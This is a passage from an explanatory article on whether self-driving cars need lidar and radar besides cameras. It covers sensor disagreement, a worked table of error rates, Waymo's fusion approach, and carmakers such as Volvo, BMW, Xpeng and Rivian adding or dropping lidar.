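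More data cannot recover what a camera failed to record. A large fleet can also have lidar, and Chinese carmakers installed 2.76 million main lidar units in 2025. Tesla's data advantage comes from selling many cars and collecting their recordings, which it could also do with lidar on board.

### When sensors disagree

In August 2025 Musk argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe, asking in a post, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). According to Teslarati, he was answering Uber's chief executive, who had said that combining the sensors was probably the right solution but that he could be proven wrong.

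The problem is real for a system in which each sensor can trigger braking on its own. Suppose a camera and a lidar make unrelated errors, and each misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and produces one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres.

| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Either sensor detects something | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Both sensors detect something | about 1 in 50 | almost none |

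Braking when either sensor detects something prevents nearly all the misses but doubles how often the car brakes unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end crash. In practice, the sensors' errors are also partly related, since fog or dirt can affect both, so the true benefit would be smaller.

Dolgov explained that Waymo uses a separate network to encode the data from each kind of sensor, then merges the results into one view before making decisions. Rather than take a simple vote between sensors, the system can learn in training to rely on lidar for distance and on the camera for the colour of a traffic light. A camera-only car avoids disagreements between different kinds of sensor, but it also loses the warning they give that a reading may be wrong.

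Extra sensors help only if the software acts on their data. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit the sides of white lorries crossing Florida highways. Both cars had radar as well as cameras, though Miller cites the crashes as evidence of the limits of vision-only driving.

Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors disagreed. Futurism pointed out at the time that Waymo was already testing on highways with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) says it now runs a driverless service on a growing network of freeways. Thirumalai told Axios that in training, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than when Waymo removed one or more. He published no figures with that statement, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim. Musk's statement that turning off radar made Teslas safer is equally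 hard to check without Tesla's test results.

### Carmakers that added or dropped lidar

Carmakers have moved in both directions since 2025, often for reasons unrelated to how well lidar works.

Volvo removed lidar from its EX90 and ES90 models in November 2025 and blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contract (Ismail, 2025, *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*). Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection the next month. Volvo had previously said lidar could reduce serious crashes by up to 20 per cent (Smy, *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*). When Volvo began compensating owners, Musk replied, "I did try to warn them." But the cars still have five radars each (Electrek, *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation*), so Volvo has not adopted Tesla's approach.

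BMW and Mercedes dropped systems that used lidar and let drivers look away from the road. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW's system worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000, while its replacement, which requires drivers to keep watching the road, is likely to cost around €1,450. BMW's head of research and development said there was not enough demand to make such systems profitable. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis also shelved its version. These decisions show that customers would not pay much for limited automation, which is not evidence that cameras could have replaced the lidar. BMW Group had credited the lidar and the other sensors with making its system reliable in the dark.

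The Chinese carmaker Xpeng is a better example for Tesla's side, because it dropped lidar as a technical choice. InsideEVs suggests that Xpeng had not designed its new AI system for lidar and would have had to re-engineer the system to use it. In Gasgoo's *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*, the company's chairman says that cars no longer need lidar. Xpeng's first mass-produced robotaxi left the production line in May 2026 with what Gasgoo calls a pure vision system, though Chinese carmakers sometimes use that phrase for cars that have radar as well as cameras but no lidar.

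Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, announced in December 2025 that future versions of its R2 would have lidar as well as cameras and radar, because lidar had become cheaper and better. Its hardware chief called the camera the "main workhorse" and said radar and lidar were critical for unusual cases, according to Grzelewski (2025), in *Rivian CEO says the EV maker’s new large driving model*. CleanTechnica's *Rivian Has A Different Take On Autonomous Cars* reports that Rivian's head of autonomy said the company wanted its sensing to be superhuman. The R2 with lidar will not reach customers until 2027. Castillo (2026), in *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, argues that cameras have improved enough for Rivian to drop lidar.

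Lidar is still spreading in China, where 21 per cent of new electric and plug-in hybrid cars had it in 2025, but regulators have not made it compulsory. They approved one Changan model, which Gasgoo describes as pure vision, to drive itself while a person remains ready to take over. A draft national standard published in June 2026 does not require specific sensors, according to Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar, Are XPENG and Tesla Panicking*. It requires a car to detect objects up to 9 metres to either side and to compensate when conditions worsen. The required detection distance ahead increases with speed, so a car with a shorter detection range would presumably have to drive more slowly.
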